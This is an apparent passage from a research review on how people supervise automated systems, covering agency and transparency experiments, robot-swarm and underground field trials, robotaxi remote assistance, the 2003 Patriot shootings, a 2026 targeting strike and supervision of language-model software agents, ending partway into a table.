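Other experiments measure the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft, which had to change heading when another aircraft appeared on its path. The software always detected the conflict, and the researchers varied who did the rest.

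| Version | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Software | Person | Person |
| 3 | Software | Software | Person |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software |

After each trial, participants estimated the delay between when the command was engaged and the message reporting the outcome. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. People tend to perceive a shorter gap between a voluntary action and its effect than between an involuntary movement and the same effect, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. After nine trials with each version, participants also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

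The estimates got longer with each increase in automation, and the ratings fell each time. Within individuals, the two measures had an average correlation of −0.84. The estimates did not differ reliably at the shortest delay, perhaps because the effect needs a delay that suits the task, as Berberian and colleagues suggest.

The first three versions are the most informative because they all ended with the same button press. Participants felt less responsible for the result when they had done less of the work before the press. The fourth version had no press, so people timed the delay from a light and a sound, which makes it harder to compare with the others. An operator who only clicks "yes" on a planner's proposals is in much the same position as someone using the third version, and may feel little responsibility for the result despite having authority over every plan.

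In this experiment, people's feeling of control followed what they actually did. The two can diverge, because a person is in control if a different order from them would have changed the result, while the feeling of control comes from cues such as effort, choice and timing. Berberian and colleagues acknowledge that the feeling often fails to follow actual control when the situation is ambiguous.

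*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. An operator who calls a play may also feel less agency, despite having decided everything important about the mission. The paper also reports that people felt more agency when they had more options. However, more options can make it harder to act in time, as the RoboFlag researchers suspected when operators had eight robots. A designer who aimed for the strongest feeling of control could therefore give a busy operator less actual control.

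People can also overestimate how much they contribute, as the self-ratings in Clare and colleagues' experiment suggest. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that the software's reliability also affects how much control people feel they have. An operator's ratings may therefore change because the software's error rate has changed, even if the available commands are the same.

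The sense of agency may still matter. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* discusses the proposal that losing it is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem. This is plausible, since people who feel that they don't affect the outcome have less reason to pay attention. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* adds that designers should consider the feeling particularly carefully when a supervisor will be held responsible for failures. But Berberian and colleagues had yet to test whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance. A useful test would be to have the software silently ignore some of the operator's orders. If the operator's ratings stayed the same, they would be a poor measure of influence on outcomes.

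### Explaining the machine's plan

If operators lose awareness because software makes decisions out of sight, an obvious remedy is to show them how the software decides, which researchers call transparency. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide transparency into three levels, matching the three parts of situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

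| Level | What the software shows | Example for a search aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed action | "Aircraft 9 will move to the northern sector" |
| 2 | Its reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | "It is the nearest aircraft with enough fuel" |
| 3 | The expected result and the uncertainty about it | "It should arrive in six minutes, but fog may delay it" |

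Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time might need only the proposed action and the likely result.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested this model with people directing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent made Plan A the wrong choice.

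*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews the results in detail. Since five of the eight recommendations were correct, we can calculate from these results how many missions people got right overall.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
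| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Accepting every plan would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%. People did only about 6 percentage points better than that with the basic display, and about 24 points better with the fullest display. This is unusually good evidence that a design change increased human influence, because the agent's recommendations were equally accurate in all three conditions. Mercado and colleagues also found no increase in workload or response time.

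Even with the fullest display, people accepted 19% of the bad plans. Two features of the experiment also favored transparency. First, the agent was wrong three times out of eight, which gave people far more reason to check it than they would have with a planner that fails once in a thousand missions. Second, the explanations were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a planner with a faulty map could give a clear and convincing explanation for flying into closed airspace.

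Other experiments in Bhaskara's review had mixed results. Wright and colleagues asked people to guide a convoy with advice from an agent. When the agent gave a reason for changing the route, such as dense fog, people accepted fewer bad suggestions. When it also said how old that information was, this benefit disappeared. Knowing the age is useful in principle, but it seems to have made the advice harder to interpret.

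Selkowitz and colleagues measured awareness directly by pausing a simulation and asking participants about a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Showing predicted outcomes improved participants' understanding of the robot's reasoning and their ability to predict what would happen. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than with the simpler displays.

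Such results don't clearly show whether people received too much information or the wrong kind. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that all the experiments it reviewed added information cumulatively, so the display that included uncertainty also had the most to read. A better experiment would show some people the uncertainty without the reasons and keep the amount of text the same.

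### Letting operators choose how much to see

One way to avoid overload is to let people open the detailed explanation only when they want it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, expected that people would then read it more carefully, because they had decided it was worth reading.

In the two experiments, 73 and 88 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 150 missions. They had to consider travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, along with conditions such as rain. The software recommended a vehicle and was right 80% of the time. The simple display showed the weight of each criterion. The detailed one also showed which vehicle the software rated higher on each criterion and how it had calculated the scores. If the software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph,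 so an attentive person could find the error.

People who could choose whether to open the detailed display did so on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though opening it added no waiting time. Twelve of the 73 people in the first experiment never opened it, and neither did 21 of the 88 in the second. In the first experiment, people tended to open it for missions they had rated as difficult. They did not open it more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

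Letting people choose between the simple and detailed displays did not make them more accurate than giving them either one all the time. In the first experiment, they accepted good recommendations 88% of the time with the simple display, 92% with the detailed one and 91% when they could choose. No arrangement reliably helped them reject bad recommendations. People also reported a higher workload when they could choose in the first experiment, but not in the second. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may have misjudged when they needed help. Participants were still improving when the experiments ended, so experienced operators might choose better.

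The researchers then combined these results with four earlier experiments on similar tasks, comparing only the two fixed displays. The detailed display made people faster and more accurate, reduced their workload and increased their trust. But all the gain in accuracy came from accepting more good recommendations. People were no better at rejecting bad ones and became more inclined to agree with the software.

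People got better at telling good recommendations from bad. They used this ability to overrule the software less often when it was right, but made no measurable progress in catching its errors. This matters a great deal for human control, because someone who approves everything also accepts every good recommendation, so accepting more of them brings people closer to that behavior. Greater obedience can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would also have led people to reject fewer bad recommendations.

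Mercado and colleagues found the opposite, with a large gain in catching errors. Their agent was wrong nearly twice as often as Tatasciore and colleagues' software, and its errors came from a lack of outside information. The software's errors were in its own calculations, and people had to find them in a graph within 30 seconds. An operator can probably catch a planner's mistake more easily when it concerns something the operator already knows, such as a new order from the commander.

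The kind of uncertainty displayed may also matter. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) used a similar vehicle task and found that showing the software's confidence in its advice did not improve accuracy. Mercado and colleagues' display gave specific warnings, such as that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain. Operators can learn what to check from a specific warning, but may not from a general statement of confidence.

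Transparency can therefore reduce unnecessary rejections, speed up decisions and sometimes improve awareness, usually without adding to workload. It less reliably helps people catch errors. It also doesn't give them practice at doing the job by hand, and lack of practice is a separate part of the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Changing the level during the work

Another remedy is to give the operator more of the work from time to time. In adaptable automation the operator controls when this happens, and in adaptive automation the system does.

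In 2012, Brian Kidwell, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues compared two ways of setting the level of automation in a simulation of one person supervising several autonomous vehicles. Participants either set the level for an image analysis task themselves or had it change according to their performance. Those who set it themselves reported more workload, but they were better at detecting changes and more confident in their decisions. The extra workload is a reasonable trade for an operator with time to spare, but it might be too much for one who is already busy 90% of the time.

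The same year, the psychologist Jürgen Sauer and two colleagues compared three ways of setting the level of automation and found that none clearly produced the best performance. They tested 36 people on a simulated process control task, in quiet conditions and in noise. One group chose the level themselves. For the second group it changed in response to events, and for the third in response to the person's performance. People who chose the level managed the system more actively and were more self-confident. Those whose level depended on their performance reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

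Performance-based changes could be unpleasant because they suddenly give a struggling operator a different job and signal that he or she has been doing badly. The system can also misinterpret a drop in performance. If an operator's score falls because he or she is studying an unusual picture, taking work away might help, but changing the display at that moment would not.

In both experiments, letting operators control the level of automation made them more confident or more active, and in the multi-vehicle experiment they were also more aware of changes. Neither experiment shows that adaptable automation removes the lumberjack effect. An operator who can choose the level may leave it high for weeks because that is easier, much as many of Tatasciore and colleagues' participants never opened the detailed display. Adaptive automation could force operators to practise, but only by overriding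 their choice.

Skills fade over months, which an experiment lasting a few hours can't show. Sauer and Alain Chavaillaz later trained people on a system with adaptable automation and tested them again eight months later. They diagnosed faults as accurately as before, but more slowly, and they trusted the automation more and themselves less. Slower diagnosis may be only a nuisance for an operator with one machine, but when the operator has twelve, every other machine that needs help also waits longer.

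## Field trials, fleets in service and accidents

In most of the experiments, one person controlled between four and twelve simulated vehicles. In November 2021, one person sent out 103 vehicles, roughly 70% of them real, in a single shift in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The shift was part of the final exercise of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme in which two teams built robot swarms for fighting in cities.

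### A hundred robots in a mock town

One of the teams, CCAST, included Raytheon BBN, Oregon State University and Smart Information Flow Technologies, the company where Miller had worked on Playbook. Brown and Adams (2023) count 44 ground robots and 139 small aircraft in the team's fleet in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. None cost more than about $3,900. Their satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, and the aircraft could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery.

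A "swarm commander" directed this fleet from a room with no view of the vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the virtual-reality interface in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and used two hand controllers to turn, enlarge or move it. Pointing at a vehicle displayed its equipment, battery level, current job and planned route. A panel on the commander's left listed the jobs under way, and one on the right listed known hazards. A flat map would have worked poorly because much of what the robots had to find was on walls or inside buildings.

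The commander gave orders by calling "tactics", which work much like plays. To surveil a building, for example, four aircraft look at its sides and a fifth at its roof. The commander could name the vehicles for a tactic, address a labelled group, or leave the choice to software called the dispatcher, which picked the nearest free vehicles with the right equipment. The commander could also use simple commands to stop a vehicle, bring it back, or nudge it a short distance so that it could plan a new route. Much of the mission came from a plan that the team had prepared and tested in simulation, which the commander released in stages by pressing virtual buttons.

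On 16 November, the team set out 91 real vehicles. The commander loaded the plan at 10:00 and launched the first wave within seconds, using eight tactics that each covered several buildings. Many aircraft then blocked one another over the launch area, and the commander nudged or stopped some of them to clear the way. DARPA had placed mock enemies around the town, which disabled so many aircraft that most were back on the ground within 15 minutes. A team member walked among them with a device that revived them, and others changed the batteries. In the first 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles, many of them more than once. The total of 103 includes virtual vehicles that the team added later in the shift.

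Virtual vehicles looked the same to the commander but were easier to manage. They always started their assigned jobs, while real ones sometimes failed to, and they never got stuck or blocked a real aircraft. The figure of 74 therefore better reflects what one person did with real machines on that shift. Two days later, CCAST set out 140 real vehicles and deployed 110 real and virtual ones, but two commanders divided the town. OFFSET's other team, from Northrop Grumman, reported in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one user had controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

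Adams and her colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. That answer is fair if supervising means giving the orders that set 100 vehicles moving. But these totals count the vehicles that received orders over a shift, not those the commander was following at any one moment. The commander alone operated the controls, but safety spotters watched the vehicles, and another team member chose which plans and tactics to issue and relayed those choices by voice.

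### How hard the commanders worked

The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. Scores of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) reached that level. The share was almost 8% on 16 November and 16% in the first 35 minutes, when official visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible.

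The 16% figure is more relevant to the question of scale than the overall 3%, because the 3% average also covers rehearsals in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles, and long periods when the radio network was down and the commander had no vehicles to command.

Both figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That average can't rise when there is more to look at, which is a serious gap for a job done in virtual reality. Stress, by contrast, inflated the estimates, because it raised the commander's heart rate and made the physical effort look greater than it was. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The study didn't test their awareness, for instance by hiding the display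 and asking where the vehicles were.

One commander said afterwards that they felt most overloaded when they couldn't trust the dispatcher to choose vehicles. The dispatcher treated real and virtual aircraft alike, so at one point the commander had to pick out virtual ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew in the launch area. In Miller's scheme, this commander needed a way to tell the software what to avoid. Without one, the only safe option was to specify every vehicle, which left no attention for the rest of the mission.

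On another occasion, the vehicles' position reports were at least half a minute late, but the commander kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander recalled. A fault on 17 November also left the commander unable to intervene. The team launched a wave at 13:31 in strong, gusty wind, and aircraft of one model began to fall out of the sky almost immediately. The interface wasn't receiving position data, so the commander had to repair the connection before issuing a recall, while colleagues urged the commander to hurry. The recall began at 13:37, six minutes after the launch of aircraft that can fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. The delay had little to do with how many vehicles one person can follow.

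### From waypoints to shared tasks underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, each team sent robots into tunnels, an unfinished nuclear power plant or caves to find objects such as backpacks and phones, usually within an hour. Only one person could direct a team's robots, and teams routinely lost contact with them because rock and concrete blocked radio signals. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, let its robots decide more at each stage.

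| Event | How the operator directed the robots | Objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Trial exercise, April 2019 | Waypoints | Not reported |
| Tunnel round, August 2019 | Mostly waypoints, although robots could explore alone | 11 of 80 |
| Urban round, February 2020 | Chose where a robot started; it explored, then came back to share its data | 15 of 80 |
| The team's own cave trial, September 2020 | Set priorities and helped stuck robots; the robots divided the tasks | 16 of 44 |

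In the tunnel round, the operators preferred waypoints because they had practised with them more. Steering by waypoints needs a working radio link, but the robots kept driving over the relay nodes that provided it. In the urban round, some robots were out of contact for up to ten minutes, and the most successful ones worked beyond radio range for long periods.

Exploring alone caused new problems. Robots that returned to share data often didn't go back to the area they had been searching, and they tended to bunch up near the entrance. They also missed narrow doorways, so the team failed to find up to six more objects. One large robot did not cross a barrier it could physically climb, because its navigation software was too conservative. In response, the team had the robots divide the work through an auction, much like the decentralised planner that Cummings and colleagues tested.

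The scores can't show how much of the improvement came from autonomy, because the team also changed its robots, radios and mapping software between rounds, and the cave course was smaller and had good radio contact throughout. Hudson and colleagues say that the robots with the most autonomy were consistently the most effective. That may be partly because a sensible operator leaves a robot alone when it is doing well and takes over when it isn't.

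As the robots took over the driving, the operator's main job became checking what they had found. In the tunnel round, the operator failed to report two real finds among the false alarms. Then, in the first urban run, the ground robots reported 13.3 possible objects a minute, more than the operator could judge, so the team raised the detection threshold until only five to seven a minute came through. By studying the map, people also found objects that the detectors had missed: three of the 11 in the tunnels, one of the 15 in the urban round and two of the 16 in the cave.

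### Guiding an auction

By the final, in September 2021, the CSIRO operator could intervene in the auction at several levels. Chen, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments* that each robot's bid for a task depends on the expected reward, how long the task will take to reach and complete, and whether it has failed before. The operator could assign a task directly or change its priority. Priority outranks reward, so a high-priority task worth one point goes ahead of an ordinary one worth a thousand. Changing priorities is cruder than adjusting weights, but an operator can predict the effect. Clare and colleagues' participants sometimes struggled to predict the effect of adjusting weights.

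The operator could also mark a region and change the priority of everything in it. A region could either have a fixed shape or cover every place that a robot could reach only by passing through a chosen point. The second kind also applied to passages nobody had mapped yet. In the final, the operator guessed that a large unexplored space lay to the right of a robot called Bear. He lowered the priority of the tasks on the left and raised those on the right, and Bear went right and found a large cave. This is only one case of an operator's correct guess about unseen ground changing what a robot did.

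Chen and colleagues also measured how each ground robot spent its running time:

| Robot | On its own tasks | On tasks the operator had assigned or prioritised | Under direct commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 66% | 4% | 30% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| Bluey (legged) | 14% | 73% | 13% |
| Bingo (legged) | 11% | 73% | 17% |

Only Rat spent most of its time on tasks that the operator had not influenced, while the two legged robots mostly followed the operator's assignments and priorities. The team lost contact with Bingo after about 20 minutes and later with Bluey, so the operator steered Bear by waypoint for most of the run, using it as a mobile radio relay to try to reach them. Bingo had fallen and couldn't get up. Being able to give a robot a new role is a strength of the design, since a robot that could only explore would have been useless as a relay. But the operator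 could do this partly because there were only four ground robots to look after.

The middle column records who set the priority, not whether the operator could still change it. A robot out of radio range can keep following the operator's priorities for a long time while the operator doesn't know what it is doing and can't stop it. The team finished second. Its one operator was pleased with the interface and didn't feel limited by it, but he sometimes had to guess why a robot had chosen a task, and his regions didn't always cover the area he had in mind.

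CoSTAR, the team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concentrated on getting robots started. In the urban round, the team had coordinated this with paper checklists, and a crew member told the operator what to do next. DARPA then cut the staff in the staging area from ten to five. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, the software assistant that replaced the checklists. The first version scheduled the tasks but still had the operator start most of them and confirm that they were done, so the operator had less to remember but more clicking to do. The second version carried out many of the tasks itself. A launch with four robots involved about 60 tasks, and the software revised the schedule every second or two. The operator still made the final decision to send each robot in.

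CoSTAR took more than five and a half minutes to launch each robot in the urban round, but launched six in 5 minutes 31 seconds in a preliminary run at the final. The team also redesigned the screen for reviewing possible finds, aiming to cut each review from 90 seconds to 15. That let it lower the detection threshold and show the operator nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. CSIRO had dealt with a similar overload by showing its operator fewer reports. CoSTAR's approach gives the operator more influence over the result, if 15 seconds is enough to judge a picture well.

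The interface, the assistant and the crew changed at the same time, so the launch times don't show how much Copilot contributed. Kaufmann and colleagues left a structured assessment of workload to future work. Launch speed also didn't decide the competition, since CoSTAR won the urban round with slow launches and came fifth in the final with faster ones.

### One person, several delivery drones

Adams sees delivery drones as an obvious use for the OFFSET results because she expects companies to want one person to be responsible for very large numbers of them. Quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, she called the work a first step and not a final solution. In the NASA talk *Future Operations*, Shively (2022) said that drone-delivery, air-taxi and cargo companies have in mind a small crew in a remote centre that shares responsibility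 for a growing number of aircraft. The crew would direct them with plays, working agreements and timelines that predict what each aircraft will do.

Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's general rule for small drones, bars a person from acting as remote pilot of more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. Large delivery companies instead work under airline-style certificates and individual exemptions, so the number of aircraft per pilot depends on what the agency has approved for each company.

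In August 2025 the agency proposed a new framework, Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, which would largely eliminate the individual pilot. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all of a company's flights, and flight coordinators would watch highly automated aircraft and step in when necessary. A company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 delivery drones in the air. This limit applies to the company's whole fleet and doesn't imply that one coordinator could safely oversee 100 drones. A final rule could differ from the proposal.

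An approved maximum is also a poor guide to how much control a supervisor has. Thirty drones flying fixed routes in clear weather may need almost nothing from their supervisor, but if a thunderstorm arrives, all thirty may need a decision at once.

### Robotaxis that ask for help

Robotaxi companies have had to say more publicly about their remote staff. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once.

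Such ratios depend on who counts as staff. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, told CNBC in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The same month, the New York Times reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per car. The figures differ by a factor of more than 20, but both may be accurate, because the first covers only remote assistants and the second covers the workers who keep the service running.

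The word "remote" also covers two different jobs, answering a car's questions and controlling the car. In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo described the first. When a car's software cannot reliably determine whether cones have closed a lane, for example, it sends camera views and a question to an agent. The agent replies or suggests a path, and the software takes this into account but keeps driving the car. The agent therefore influences one decision, at a moment the software selects. Someone who controls a car can also start a movement without being asked, forbid one, or stop the car.

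This arrangement makes high ratios possible, because agents needn't watch cars that are doing well. It also means that agents can help only when the software detects a problem. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Its software had misjudged the collision and failed to detect that she was underneath, so nothing triggered a request for help before the car moved.

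Waiting for requests also works badly when many cars need the same help at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for an agent to confirm. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

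Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. If a question takes 20 seconds to answer, 70 agents can handle 210 a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to ask once every 14 minutes. If 1,000 cars in one city each start asking every two minutes, they send 500 questions a minute, more than twice what the agents can handle. The fan-out formula doesn't allow for such surges. Allowing cars to proceed without confirmation would shorten the queue, but the agents would have less control over what happens at the junctions.

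### The Patriot shootings

A person who approves a machine's proposals has more formal authority than one who answers its questions, but may still know very little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

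The Patriot crew had the authority not to fire. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on recognising general types of threat than on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they also lacked a good picture of other air traffic. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Like the 737 MAX pilots, the crew could stop the automation but had little information showing that they should.

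Ten days later, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, concluded that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

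With so many friendly aircraft flying, even very accurate software needs a sceptical operator. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would then produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who never saw the software make a mistake in training would have no reason to expect so many false alarms. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

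### A thousand targets in a day

The Patriot crew had a minute to make one decision. Decisions came much faster in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and this raised the question of what approval means at that speed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, a military targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

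If a single officer had approved a thousand targets in a day without a break, they would have had an average of 86 seconds for each. Ten officers working at all times could have spent over 14 minutes on each. Neither the number of people who approved targets nor the time they took is public. Planners may also have chosen and checked many of the targets weeks before the war, in which case the pace of the strikes would be weak evidence of how quickly people made the decisions. Checking targets in advance would be what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control, which depends on nothing important changing before the strike.

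More review time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something new. Press reports citing US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have made the same mistake after studying it for 14 minutes as after 14 seconds. To approve the strike meaningfully, the officer would have needed a recent picture of the building, or a warning that the existing one was old, as well as enough time and authority to delay the strike.

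Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

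Amodei's statement and the press reports could both be true, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on what the software presents. Palantir could be right too, if the fault lay in the data people supplied. It isn't established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or whether the warnings reached anyone who could have stopped it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. Until it does, the case justifies asking for approval times and rejection rates, but it isn't evidence that automation caused the deaths.

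### Why these records can't settle the question

Each kind of record leaves out cases needed for a fair comparison. Field trials favour skilled and committed operators. A competition team gives the controls to someone who knows the system well and fixes problems between rounds. The results show what expert operators with plenty of helpers can achieve, but an average employee on a night shift may do much worse.

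Companies choose what to disclose beyond what regulators or legislators require. A low ratio of staff to vehicles can make a service look efficient, and a low rate of requests for help can make its software look capable. Neither figure measures how often a person should have intervened but didn't. A company could also improve both figures by setting its vehicles to request help less often, even if their driving had not improved.

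Accident reports have the opposite bias, because investigators start from a failure. Suppose one system proposes 100 mistaken engagements and its operators reject 99, while another proposes one and its operators approve it. Each system produces one accident, and the two investigations might read much alike because the 99 rejections would leave few traces. Investigators can still establish in detail what a crew knew and how long it had to act, which trials and disclosures seldom do.

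A working fleet could provide a better comparison without putting anyone at risk. A robotaxi company could mix recorded situations with known answers into its agents' queues and randomly vary how many cars each agent covers, to measure how accuracy and waiting times change with that number. It could also show agents recordings of cars that made a mistake without asking for help, to find out whether someone watching would have noticed in time.

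## User studies and usage records of software agents

Software agents leave fuller records than robotaxis or air-defence batteries because every order, approval and interruption passes through a computer. Most now run on large language models, take instructions in ordinary language and can work in large teams. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that Google's engineers now supervise autonomous teams of agents, which sounds much like the job of the operator with twelve search aircraft.

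### What differs from vehicles

Many jobs for software agents have no clear end, unlike the search for a missing boat, which ends when an aircraft finds it or the team has covered the area. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft prototype in which a person and several agents work on web tasks together. In one set of test tasks, a web page displayed a password once the agent had succeeded, so the agent kept trying until it got one. Other sets gave no sign of success, and the agent had to decide for itself when to stop. On tasks like these, an operator who receives a notice of completion learns only that the agent has stopped.

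Software agents also tend to lack the fixed task model that Playbook used to reject impossible plans. Magentic-UI writes a new plan for each request, as a list of steps in ordinary English. The operator never has to settle for an unsuitable play, but the software has no list of known subtasks to check whether the plan is complete.

The output of software agents can also be slow to check. Faults in a long piece of code are harder to spot than an aircraft that has left its strip on a map. A team at Google Cloud found that the bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. One change was so large that no single reviewer could understand all of it.

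The time a person spends checking an agent's work limits how many agents they can direct, a number called fan-out. If an agent works for 55 minutes and the person then needs 5 minutes to check the result and give the next order, fan-out is 60 / 5 = 12. If this takes the person 30 minutes, fan-out falls to 85 / 30, or about 2.8. Letting the agent work twice as long doesn't help if it produces twice as much to check, since 170 / 60 is also about 2.8.

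Machines that act on the physical world are easier to constrain than software agents. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe their own system for engineering and space operations, in which AI models only propose actions. A rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and the final decision rests on validated physics. Closed airspace is such a limit, because a route either crosses the boundary or doesn't. Software has some equivalents, such as automatic code tests and Magentic-UI's option to restrict its agents to a list of approved websites, but no physics model can confirm that a summary of forty research papers includes everything important.

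### The case for teaming

Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision is a poor fit for systems built on large general-purpose models, for five reasons:

1. The systems process information too fast, and on too large a scale, for a person to monitor, interpret and correct them in time.
2. They can't reliably recognise and report what they are unable to do.
3. Their behaviour varies, so operators don't know what to expect and designers can't list in advance when a person should step in.
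4. They are so complex that a display with enough information about their state may overwhelm the operator.
5. Operators lose their sense of agency and may stop feeling morally responsible for the results.

Tsamados and colleagues describe supervision as "negative control", in which a person steps in only to correct something that has gone wrong. They prefer "positive control", in which the person contributes to the system's behaviour throughout. They think teaming can provide this if it meets four requirements. Team members need a shared understanding of their tasks, roles and limits, and ways to tell each other about changes and doubts. They must also be able to commit to a course of action, so that others can rely on it and notice any departure from it. Finally, they need conventions, which they build by working together repeatedly.

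Most of these reasons also count against a machine teammate. An agent that works too fast to follow and doesn't detect its own limits is hard to work with, whatever the relationship is called. Tsamados and colleagues consider the shared picture the most difficult requirement for these models. They attribute this partly to a lack of reasoning and planning. That explanation is dated now that agents write most of Google's new code, but it is still difficult to predict what an agent will do.

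The case for positive control is stronger. Ordinary language lets a person redirect an agent at any point, without a special command for every change. But Sheridan's supervisor also plans, teaches and sets new goals, so a person can have positive control over a tool too. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute over tools and teammates to J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, computing pioneers of the 1960s. He argues that both approaches need a shared understanding of the task, the equipment, the team and each party's role. Designers who reject the word "teaming" therefore still have good reason to adopt its requirements.

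Tsamados and colleagues also list obstacles to their proposal. A review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams found a severe lack of real-world testing, and most of the experiments used short simulated tasks. Realistic tests of systems that keep producing new behaviour are expensive. Researchers have no clear measures of whether a team acts in legally and socially acceptable ways. Organisations must decide how much risk they will accept, and for some tasks they may rule out an unpredictable system even with a person in control.

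As expected, the spread of language models has provided more chances to observe people and AI working together, though the controlled studies are still mostly short.

### Editing the plan

Editing an agent's plan can improve or worsen the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, in a simulated environment. An agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct or replace each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

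Three of the tasks show why the averages hardly differed. The table gives the share of correct results.

| What participants could change | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
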